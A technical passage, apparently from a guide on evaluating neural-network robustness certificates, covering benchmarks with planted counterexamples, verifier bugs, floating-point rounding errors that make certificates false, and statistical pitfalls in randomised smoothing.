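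Zhou and colleagues used small networks with two classes and random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. For each network they chose ten inputs and planted a point near the edge of each one's budget, with every number shifted by at least 98% of ε. They also included ten regular inputs without planted points, so that a developer couldn't assume that every certificate was wrong. They trained each network on the sum of two losses:

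L = L_planted + L_adversarial.

The first loss trains the network to misclassify the planted points, but only until the wrong class leads by a margin of 0.01. Without this cap, the wrong class could lead by so much that PGD would easily find the planted point. The second loss is the usual adversarial training loss, which trains the network to resist PGD everywhere else. This training uses PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and reuses the changes found in the last 300 epochs. When Zhou and colleagues used only the newest change, as adversarial training normally does, no planted point stayed hidden in any of the four settings.

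After training, they attacked each planted input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, for a total of up to five million steps per input. They discarded every planted input on which an attack found a counterexample, which left 206 of the 260 planted inputs in 26 networks.

The attacks' power was 21%, since all 260 planted points fooled their networks but the attacks succeeded on only 54 of the inputs. At that power, zero violations in 1,000 certified inputs would limit false certificates to about 1.4%, not 0.3%. An ordinary network should be easier to attack, since nobody has trained it to hide adversarial examples, but these attacks were also far more thorough than most. The hidden examples occupy very small regions. In one network with ε = 0.5, they lay on average only 0.00026 from the nearest point that the network classified correctly.

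Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per input: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two forms of branch and bound, one that splits the problem by the states of the network's units and one that splits it by input region. The table counts false certificates and lists only networks on which at least one verifier produced one. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the first number is for splitting by units and the second for splitting by input region.

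| Network | Input numbers | ε | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 75 | 0.2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 25 | 0.5 | 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| Tanh units | 75 | 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 25 | 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 75 | 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |

Zhou and colleagues report these results as percentages, so the first row looks as serious as the last, even though the "100%" in the first row comes from a single input. The evidence against Marabou 2023 is much stronger, with 29 false certificates on 30 inputs.

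Many of the zeros are weak evidence that a verifier is sound. On the tanh and transformer networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified no regular inputs either, so they were unlikely to issue a false certificate. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 issued no false certificates on any network, but they certified no regular inputs on the average-pooling networks, and neither supported the transformers. The zeros are stronger evidence on the simplest convolutional networks, where α,β-CROWN certified 18 of 40 regular inputs when it split by units, but none of the 36 planted ones.

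Zhou and colleagues also inserted errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark detected it. They shrank ε and the bounds inside the network by the same fraction. On the four networks they tried, the first false certificate appeared only when this fraction reached between 26% and 50%. A reduction of just over 2% leaves the planted point outside the region that the verifier checks, but the verifier's bounds are probably still too loose to certify the smaller region. A smaller error, such as GloRo's 6% overestimate of a radius, could therefore pass this benchmark without producing any false certificates.

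### An error shared by two verifiers

The false certificates on the average-pooling networks came from auto_LiRPA, the library that also had the faulty bound on x². An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the pixels at each position. The library computed bounds as if the kernel size (the width of the window) always equalled the stride (how far the window moves each time). When they differed, the bounds were unsound, and the library gave no warning.

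A row of five pixels shows how this can go wrong. Suppose their values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the kernel size is 2 and the stride is 3. The second window covers the last two pixels, with an average of 0.55. If the network's margin is this average minus 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower both pixels and bring the margin to

(0.6 + 0.3)/2 − 0.5 = −0.05.

A certifier that assumes a stride of 2 places the second window over the third and fourth pixels instead. It computes a lower bound of

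(0.8 + 0.6)/2 − 0.5 = 0.2

and certifies the input. In this example, checking the bounds with no perturbation would reveal the mistake at once, because the certifier would compute a second average of 0.8 when the layer's actual output is 0.55.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate programs from different research groups, but both use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. When they split by units, both approved the same nine planted inputs in one network. Anyone who compared the two verifiers on that network would have seen complete agreement on nine false certificates. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the error, and both verifiers adopted the correction.

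Agreement between verifiers is better evidence when they share neither code nor methods. An evaluator should find out which libraries each one uses to compute bounds, solve optimisation problems and read network files.

### Marabou's unexplained certificates

Nobody has established why Marabou 2023 issued 29 false certificates. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with the quadratic programming engine in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The false tanh results did not recur in the 2024 version. That version doesn't support vision transformers, so it can't be used to check whether the problem with them is gone.

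The transformer problem had already affected VNN-COMP in 2023, when the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant found a counterexample to any of the benchmark's properties, and Marabou reported all of them as proved. According to Zhou and colleagues, the organisers later found Marabou's result unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Comparing verifiers' results had not been enough to expose the mistake. If one verifier proves a property and the others time out, there is no disagreement to investigate. A false certificate may then look like an advance, because no other verifier could solve the problem.

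### What the competition catches

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answer in advance, so the 150-point penalty deters false proofs only if other tools often find counterexamples to them. A verifier gains points on average as long as the organisers reject fewer than one in 16 of its answers. If 30% of its proofs were false and other tools refuted only a fifth of those, its score would still be slightly positive.

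*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports scores under two rules. The first requires a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers rerun it. The second lets it fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶, to allow for rounding differences between machines. For the seven tools in the main track, the organisers marked very different numbers of answers wrong under the two rules.

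| Tool | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, 10⁻⁶ tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

As with the 2026 counts, some of these may be undemonstrated violations rather than false certificates. Rounding also makes it hard to tell which count is more accurate.

NNV's 19 wrong answers all came from one benchmark, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. NNV claimed to have proved 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. Under the exact rule, the organisers gave both tools credit, and NNV came first on this benchmark. Under the rule with the tolerance, it came last, with −1,140 points. One of NNV's methods offers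 only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

The 2025 competition also included a small version of SoundnessBench, with 50 properties that all had planted counterexamples, so every claimed proof was probably an error. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18. Under the exact rule, these 30 answers earned 300 points, even though α,β-CROWN also received full marks for counterexamples to all 50 properties. With the tolerance, the two tools lost 4,500 points for the same answers. The organisers say they will explore using known correct answers in future competitions, which would prevent such outcomes.

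Planting counterexamples doesn't always require special training. For another 2025 benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logic formulas, half of which had a solution, and encoded each as a small ReLU network. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the right answer is always known. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems. Because half of the benchmark's properties are true, it can also expose a tool that reports violations that don't exist.

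Most benchmarks still have no known answers. On a 2025 benchmark of object-detection networks, NNV reported 71 of 72 properties as proved, ten more than α,β-CROWN, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs may be correct, but NNV's record on CIFAR-100 is a good reason to check them.

The 2026 competition had the same gap. In the results that Ladner and colleagues list for the vision-transformer benchmark, one tool reported proofs of at least ten properties for which the other tools gave no answer, taking less than 1.5 seconds for each. A false proof of any of these properties would therefore have earned the same ten points as a true one.

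## Checking for rounding errors

A certifier whose code follows its theorem exactly can still issue a false certificate because of rounding. The theorem is about real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, but a computer stores each number in floating-point form, as a fixed number of binary digits and a power of two that sets the scale. It rounds the result of every operation to fit this form. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, the 32-bit format keeps 24, and the 16-bit format keeps 11.

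The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 binary digits, so 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to 2⁵³. The value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of the operations:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

A single layer of a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and software libraries add them in whatever order runs fastest on the hardware. Different orders can produce different rounding errors, which usually change only the last few digits of the result.

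Rounding can make a certificate false in three ways. The certifier may round a radius up. If the certifier uses an optimisation program, rounding may lead that program to a wrong answer. And the deployed network may round differently from the one the certifier analysed.

### Radii that round up

If an input has a margin of 2 and the margin can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, the true radius is 2/3, but a computer that keeps four decimal digits reports 0.6667. A change of size 0.66668 is inside the reported radius but outside the true one. In 64-bit arithmetic the gap is only about 10⁻¹⁶ wide, but Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples in such gaps.

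They began with linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The decision boundary is flat, so the exact radius is simply the distance to it, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Any overestimate, however small, takes in points on the other side. The search has three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the boundary is nearest. For a linear classifier, this is the direction of w. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each input, so the search uses the direction for that region and updates it as it moves.
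2. Move in that direction by exactly the reported radius.
3. Try thousands of tiny variations, in which each number in the change either stays the same or moves to one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. Check whether any variation stays within the radius and changes the classifier's answer.

Ordinary PGD is very unlikely to find the points where rounding errors make a certificate fail. For a single pixel, there are about 131,000 different 64-bit floating-point numbers between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³², and PGD's steps jump over nearly all of them. The gradient doesn't help either, because rounding errors don't follow it. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, an attack succeeded with a change of size 333.6087764918924, just below the certified radius of 333.6087764918925.

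Calculating the size of the attacker's change also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The weaker test computes the size in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it can accept a change that is slightly too large. The stricter test uses a guaranteed upper bound on the size. A dash in the table means that they did not run the stricter test.

| Target | Success rate, ordinary measurement | Success rate, guaranteed upper limit |
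|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Over 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers on MNIST, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Neural network on MNIST | 15.83% | – |
| Network with a single hidden unit | 2.6% | – |

The rate for random classifiers levels off at around 50% because a computed radius is about as likely to round down as up. On MNIST, Jin and colleagues trained one linear classifier for each pair of digits. The median success rate over the 45 pairs was 2.16% with the ordinary measurement, so the 23.24% is far from typical. With the stricter test, the search found no violation for 34 of the pairs. The 0.16% is about three images in 2,000.

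The two neural-network results come from a different procedure. Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example by taking very small steps, then ran a verifier on the original image with the radius set to exactly that example's distance. For the larger network, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. The verifier used the Gurobi solver, so some of these errors may come from Gurobi rather than from a rounded-up radius.

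An evaluator who finds a possible violation can measure the size of the change without rounding errors. Every floating-point number is a fraction, so a program can calculate the squared size exactly and compare it with the squared radius, without taking a square root. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) confirmed every violation this way.

### Safety margins and interval arithmetic

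Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius is not enough in general, because the rounding error depends on the number of inputs, the size of the values and the model. They built a linear classifier that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1. In another example, with up to 1,000 inputs of 3.3 billion each, the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

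The error in that example was tiny relative to the radius, which was about 3 × 10¹⁶, so subtracting even a millionth of the radius would have covered it. But percentage margins can fail too. GloRo's error with tiny weights made radii about 6% too large, and nobody would have known to subtract 6% without first finding the error. A margin is only safe if it comes from an analysis of the calculation the computer actually performs.

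Interval arithmetic with outward rounding automates this analysis. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and after every operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. On the four-digit computer, 2/3 becomes [0.6666, 0.6667], and the certifier returns the lower limit, 0.6666. Jin and colleagues prove that the lower limit is a sound radius if the original theorem is correct and every operation in the radius calculation has an interval version. When they applied the method to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% under both measurements. They did not test it on neural networks.

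In interval bound propagation, rounding the ends of an interval to the nearest floating-point number can make the interval slightly too narrow, so that it misses a value the network can produce. A sound implementation has to round the lower end down and the upper end up.

### Errors in optimisation solvers

Some complete verifiers express the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem, with linear constraints and variables that record whether each ReLU is on or off. They pass this problem to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, the verifier certifies the input. But the solver uses floating-point arithmetic and may rearrange the calculation to save time.

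Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited this in MIPVerify, a verifier of this type. They built small networks that depend on the same kind of cancellation as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, and tested 8,500 settings with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK). Every network had adversarial examples, but MIPVerify reported that none existed, whichever solver it used. Agreement between three separately developed solvers therefore did not show that the result was correct. Such a network could also hide a backdoor, a secret pattern in the input that gives an attacker control of the network's answer. Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

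Solver and rounding errors can also affect networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify's certificates for two normally trained networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They took 32 images from each dataset and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then looked for violations of the certificates in five implementations of the networks' convolution layers, all included in the machine learning library PyTorch.

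The attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, the fastest method, rounds less accurately than the others and accounted for 32 successes in 64 attempts. The other four methods had between 8 and 18 each. A certificate that survived the attack on one implementation could therefore be false on another with the same weights.

Loose bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so it issued no false certificates for the dimmed images. That protection failed when Jia and Rinard designed their own network, for which CROWN did issue a false certificate. They found violations on all five implementations.

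Jia and Rinard consider several remedies. A solver that calculates with exact fractions would avoid rounding, but it would probably be too slow, and the program that sets up the problem would also have to be exact. A solver that always rounds in the safe direction is more practical. They also consider restricting the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that the verifier can reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly. They reject verifying at ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that a solver's error is smaller than the difference.

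An evaluator who uses an ordinary solver should at least report the solver's tolerance, the amount by which it allows a solution to violate a constraint. Listing the certificates whose worst-case margin is no larger than that tolerance also helps, since these are the most likely to be false.

### The network that people actually run

A certifier that calculates exactly can still be wrong about a network that makes rounding errors. Murray demonstrated this with the verified certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had built to replace GloRo's. The certifier uses exact fractions and no outside solver, but its proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic, when the networks actually ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

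Murray first looked for any violation, on the same MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that the certifier's developers had used. Murray moved from a test image to a point very close to the decision boundary, then looked for a certified input next to one that the model classified differently. Murray stopped the search after finding 30 violations for each model. Their radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii were below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic and between 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.

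The largest radius found in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1/70,000 of the smallest standard ℓ2 budget for the three models, which is 0.141. A second search used the standard budgets, started from certified test images and allowed only 8-bit images, whose pixels take one of 256 brightness levels. It found no violations on any of the three models.

Murray explains that such a certificate can be false only if the rounding errors in the margins of the original and altered images together exceed the slack plus the looseness of the Lipschitz bound. The slack is the amount by which the input passed the certifier's test. On ordinary 32-bit models, rounding errors are tiny and most certified images have more than enough slack to cover them.

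Someone who controls the weights can remove this protection. Murray altered the three models so that their exact outputs stayed almost the same while their rounding errors grew by about a million times. The MNIST model's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved nearly the same images, but the search now found violations at the standard budgets.

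| Model | ℓ2 budget | False certificates found, ordinary model | False certificates found, altered model | Share of the altered model's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss violations. The altered images all have 8-bit pixels, so an attacker could save them as image files. The certifier cannot distinguish an altered model from an ordinary one, because their Lipschitz bounds are the same and their margins are nearly identical.

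A malicious model can also behave differently from one computer to another. Murray describes work by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) in which features of the computing environment, such as the order of additions or the numerical precision, trigger a backdoor. An auditor could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, while users with different hardware got the malicious behaviour. No verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for every deployment.

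### Soundness in theory and in deployment

A verifier is sound in theory if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, but to be sound for a deployment, its bounds must contain every output the deployed program can produce. Even a verifier that rounds outward can be sound only in theory. For example, if it computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ by subtracting the large numbers first, it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. If the deployed program adds the 1 first, it returns 0, which is outside the interval.

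If the verifier follows the deployed program's order, it first rounds 2⁵³ + 1 outward to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives [0, 2], which contains both answers. To cover a deployment, a verifier must use the same order and precision, or allow for every order the hardware might choose. Allowing for every order widens the bounds, so the verifier can approve fewer inputs.

Rounding can also change how the functions inside a network behave. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, which divides x by 1 + |x|, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version of SoftSign sometimes does. Bound propagation evaluates an increasing function only at the two ends of an interval, so if the computed function decreases somewhere between them, an output can fall outside the bounds.

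General software verification tools can catch such problems by checking the network's code, since they can model floating-point arithmetic exactly. According to Murray, this works only for small networks so far. The largest network in a recent benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of the benchmark's problems.

Most of the widely used neural network verifiers ignore rounding errors. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward to allow for errors in its own calculations. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, can also account for rounding in the network.

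### The cost of allowing for rounding

Murray's own certifier extends the usual Lipschitz test. It certifies an input if, for every rival class,

m̂(x) − K · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the deployed network computes and K limits how fast the exact margin can change. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at x itself, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. The test needs both because the proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, uses the Lipschitz bound to reach the exact margin at x′, and then returns to the computed margin there.

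Suppose the computed margin is 0.50 and K · ε is 0.42. The usual test passes with a slack of 0.08. If E₁ is 0.01 and E₂ is 0.02, the new test passes with a slack of 0.05. If E₁ is 0.04 and E₂ is 0.05, the new test fails and the certifier must not issue a certificate, because rounding errors could total 0.09, which is more than the original slack.

To obtain E₁ and E₂, the certifier follows the worst possible error through the network. If D is the limit on the error that enters a layer, the limit on the error that leaves it is

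D_new = α · D + β.

Here α is slightly more than the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and β covers the rounding errors the layer adds. The limits hold regardless of the order in which numbers are added. The certifier also checks that no value can grow too large for the number format.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and certified nothing on the altered models at the standard budgets. The table gives its certified accuracy on ordinary 32-bit models. HIGGS contains particle physics data, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten its limits.

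| Model | Rounding ignored | Worst-case limits | Limits tightened by 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

With the worst-case limits, certified accuracy falls by less than four percentage points for five of the six models, but by more than half for the CIFAR-10 model. The attack at the standard budget found no violation among the CIFAR-10 certificates, so this fall doesn't mean that half of them were false. The worst-case limits are probably far above the errors that actually occur. Murray attributes the larger fall on CIFAR-10 to the size of its inputs, because larger inputs produce larger rounding errors and CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger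 in relation to ε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the EMNIST model with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

Allowing for rounding lowers ERAN's certified accuracy more. In its own 32-bit setting, ERAN's certified accuracy is 90.46% on MNIST but at most 0.02% on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and both EMNIST models. Allowing for rounding doesn't reduce either certifier's certified accuracy on 64-bit networks, but neither can certify any inputs on 16-bit networks.

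Murray's guarantee applies only when the computer rounds the result of each operation in the standard way. The tests ran on an ordinary processor under those conditions. Many GPU routines combine several operations or mix precisions, and the theory doesn't yet cover them.

### When rounding matters

For an ordinary 32-bit model from a trusted source, rounding is unlikely to change certified accuracy noticeably at the usual budgets. Rounding does produce false certificates, but they lie at the very edge of the certified radius or at radii too small to matter. Most also need pixel values that no normal image file can store. Code errors, such as a missing √2 or a budget in the wrong units, are a much greater danger, so an evaluator with limited time should look for those first.

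Rounding deserves far more attention if the weights come from an untrusted source or the model runs in 16-bit arithmetic. An attacker who supplies the weights may have chosen them to make rounding errors large, and even ordinary rounding errors are thousands of times larger in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit.

A quick check is to run the certified test images through the network in both the deployed format and 64-bit arithmetic, and compare the margins. If the largest difference is 10⁻⁶ and the smallest slack is 10⁻³, rounding is very unlikely to have made any of the certificates false. The difference should be easy to see on models like the ones Murray altered.

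But the check can't rule out a hidden backdoor. In the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues built for MNIST, the rounding error had no effect until the top left pixel was brighter than a set level. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the ordinary test set would have shown nothing unusual.

### What to record

Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations of a network their results cover. Evaluators can do the same for certified accuracy by recording the conditions under which the network and the certifier ran.

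| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number format of the weights, the intermediate values and the running sums | A network may store values in 16 bits but add them in 32 |
| Processor or GPU model, library versions and convolution method | Each can change the order of additions |
| Batch size | A library may choose a different routine for one image than for 64 |
| Treatment of numbers close to zero | Some software replaces them with zero |
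| Number format and rounding direction in the certifier | Ordinary rounding can make a radius too large |
| Solver, version and tolerance | A solver may accept slightly wrong solutions |

The entry on numbers close to zero is easy to overlook. Murray found that TensorFlow, another common machine learning library, replaces 32-bit numbers smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. The effect on an ordinary network is tiny, but a proof that assumes standard rounding does not account for it.

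Changing the batch size may change the last digits of a network's scores, even when the weights and hardware stay the same. This could happen if the certifier processed images one at a time but users send them in batches of 64. An evaluator should therefore rerun any violation, and a sample of the certified images, at the batch sizes users will choose.

These records also show when a certificate no longer applies. For example, if a company converts a certified 32-bit model to 16 bits to save memory, the conversion rounds every weight, so the company has to run the certifier again.

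## Checking certificates that rest on random sampling

A certificate from randomised smoothing can be false even if the code is correct and there is no rounding error. The program can only estimate the winning class's share of the vote from random samples, and an unlucky sample makes the estimate, and therefore the radius, too large.

### The algorithm

Most smoothing papers use the certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues or a close relative of it. For one image it works as follows:

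1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the image, classify them all, and call the most common answer A.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies, with new noise, and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on A's true vote share. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

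A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. A class that isn't the real winner has at most half the vote, so the algorithm will almost always abstain in step 4.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the true share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. If σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 that a true share of 0.9 would give. With only 100 copies, 90 of which vote for A, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

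If all n copies vote for A, the chance of that result at share p is pⁿ. Setting it equal to α gives p = α^(1/n), so the largest radius the algorithm can ever return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on the vote share | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 1.60 |
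| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 1.91 |

More samples raise this limit very slowly. A radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 samples and a radius of 5σ about 24 million.

The limit can also be used to check published tables. Cohen and colleagues' summary of ImageNet results lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, but with 100,000 samples no image can get a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. Their detailed results list 19% for σ = 1.0 and zero for σ = 0.5, so the summary has the wrong σ. The clean accuracy beside it is wrong for the same reason and should be 44%, not 57%.

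### False certificates from correct code

At α = 0.001, correct code may issue up to 10 false certificates on average across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The real number is probably lower. A bound that is too high makes a certificate false only if the classifier's answer changes within the reported radius, and a smoothed classifier is often robust beyond the radius that the formula certifies. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one of its inputs.

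They call the usual figure "approximate" certified accuracy for this reason, and they give a correction. If the algorithm certifies a share Y/m of m test images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is no lower than

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

For an approximate certified accuracy of 50% and α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers the figure to 49.8% with 10,000 images and 49.0% with 500. Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results. That is reasonable for a figure of 50%, but the correction matters if a method leads a table by half a percentage point on 500 images.

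Some users need every certificate to be true. Dividing α by 10,000 is enough to give 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates at once, and it only reduces the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

### Mistakes in the confidence bound

Small mistakes in steps 1 to 3 can raise the failure rate above α. For example, if the program reuses the selection samples to estimate the vote share, the estimate tends to be too high because the class was chosen for doing well in those samples. When two classes each have half the vote, either can win by chance, so the failure rate doubles.

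Another mistake is to pass the wrong error rate to the function that computes the bound. Cohen and colleagues use a function for two-sided intervals, which splits the error rate between the two ends, so they pass it 2α and keep only the lower end. Someone who copies the 2α into a one-sided function doubles the failure rate. Forgetting the 2 in the original function is harmless, because it only makes the radii slightly too small.

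| Version of the code | How often the bound exceeds the true share |
|---|---|
| Correct | At most 0.1% |
| Two-sided function given α | At most 0.05% |
| Selection samples reused | Up to 0.2% |
| One-sided function given 2α | Up to 0.2% |
| Best of 10 runs kept for each image | Up to 1% |
| Two-sided function given 0.999 instead of 0.001 | About 50% |

Code that estimates the runner-up's share separately can contain a related mistake, which is failing to split α between the two bounds. The general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on every other class's share. The split is needed because both bounds must hold. Cohen and colleagues avoid it by setting p_B to 1 − p_A.

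Attacks are a poor way to find most of these mistakes, since a failure rate of 0.2% leaves very few false certificates to find. A better test replaces the network with a random number generator that outputs class A with a known probability, such as 0.5, and class B otherwise. The evaluator runs the certifier 100,000 times and counts how often its bound exceeds the known probability of the class it chose. Correct code should fail about 100 times or fewer, while code that reuses its selection samples should fail about 200 times. The test takes little computation because it doesn't run a neural network.

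### A different noise level for each image

The standard certificate may not hold if σ is chosen separately for each image. A defence might do this because a large σ allows large radii but makes the noisy images harder to classify. The proof compares the votes at x with the votes at a nearby x′ and assumes that both use the same σ, so the formula no longer applies if the rule for choosing σ gives x′ a different value.

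Even a small difference in σ matters, because images contain so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √3072 = 27.7, and the length rarely differs from this by more than 1. Suppose the base classifier answers A for every point more than 26.6 from x, and B for every closer point. A gets 99.9% of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of about 1.5. If σ is lowered by 5%, to 0.475, the typical length of the noise falls to 26.3. Most noisy copies are then in the region for B, so the answer changes to B for the same image.

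Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much σ can vary between inputs. On CIFAR-10, at a vote share of 0.999, no certificate at x can cover a neighbour whose σ is less than 95.3% of the σ at x. The limit is 90.8% on MNIST and 99.4% on ImageNet. In practice σ has to vary even less, because these limits apply to neighbours extremely close to x.

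They conclude that three earlier methods, which searched for the best σ for each test image, had no valid proof behind their certificates. The developers of one later acknowledged the problem and adopted a fix similar to that of a fourth method, which divides the input space into regions with a constant σ and keeps every certified ball inside one region. But the regions depend on the order in which images arrive. An attacker could exploit this, and restarting the system could invalidate certificates it had already issued.

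Súkeník and colleagues' own solution is a rule for σ with a proven limit on how fast σ can change, for example by about 1% per unit of distance. Their certifier assumes the worst σ that the rule could give at each distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this did better than a constant σ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, and generally worse at 0.5. They could not use it on ImageNet because of numerical problems. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) finds no notable improvement in certified accuracy over ordinary smoothing.

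An evaluator can look for this error by checking whether the code sets σ from the image. If it does, the paper needs a proof that covers that rule, because the formula of Cohen and colleagues doesn't. Choosing the best σ for each column of a results table is a milder problem. Every figure may be correct, but the figures belong to different classifiers, and a user can deploy only one.

### Fewer samples in use than in certification

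Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies is too slow for most applications, so a deployed system may use only 100. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, stress that the certificate describes an ideal classifier that counts infinitely many votes. The deployed classifier counts only a sample, so its answers can differ from one call to the next near the edge of the certified radius.

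Suppose an attacker moves an image to a point inside the certified radius where A's true share is only 52%. The certificate is correct, because A still has the larger true share. But a plain majority vote over 100 copies gives B more votes than A about 31% of the time. With 10,000 copies, this happens about once in 30,000 attempts.

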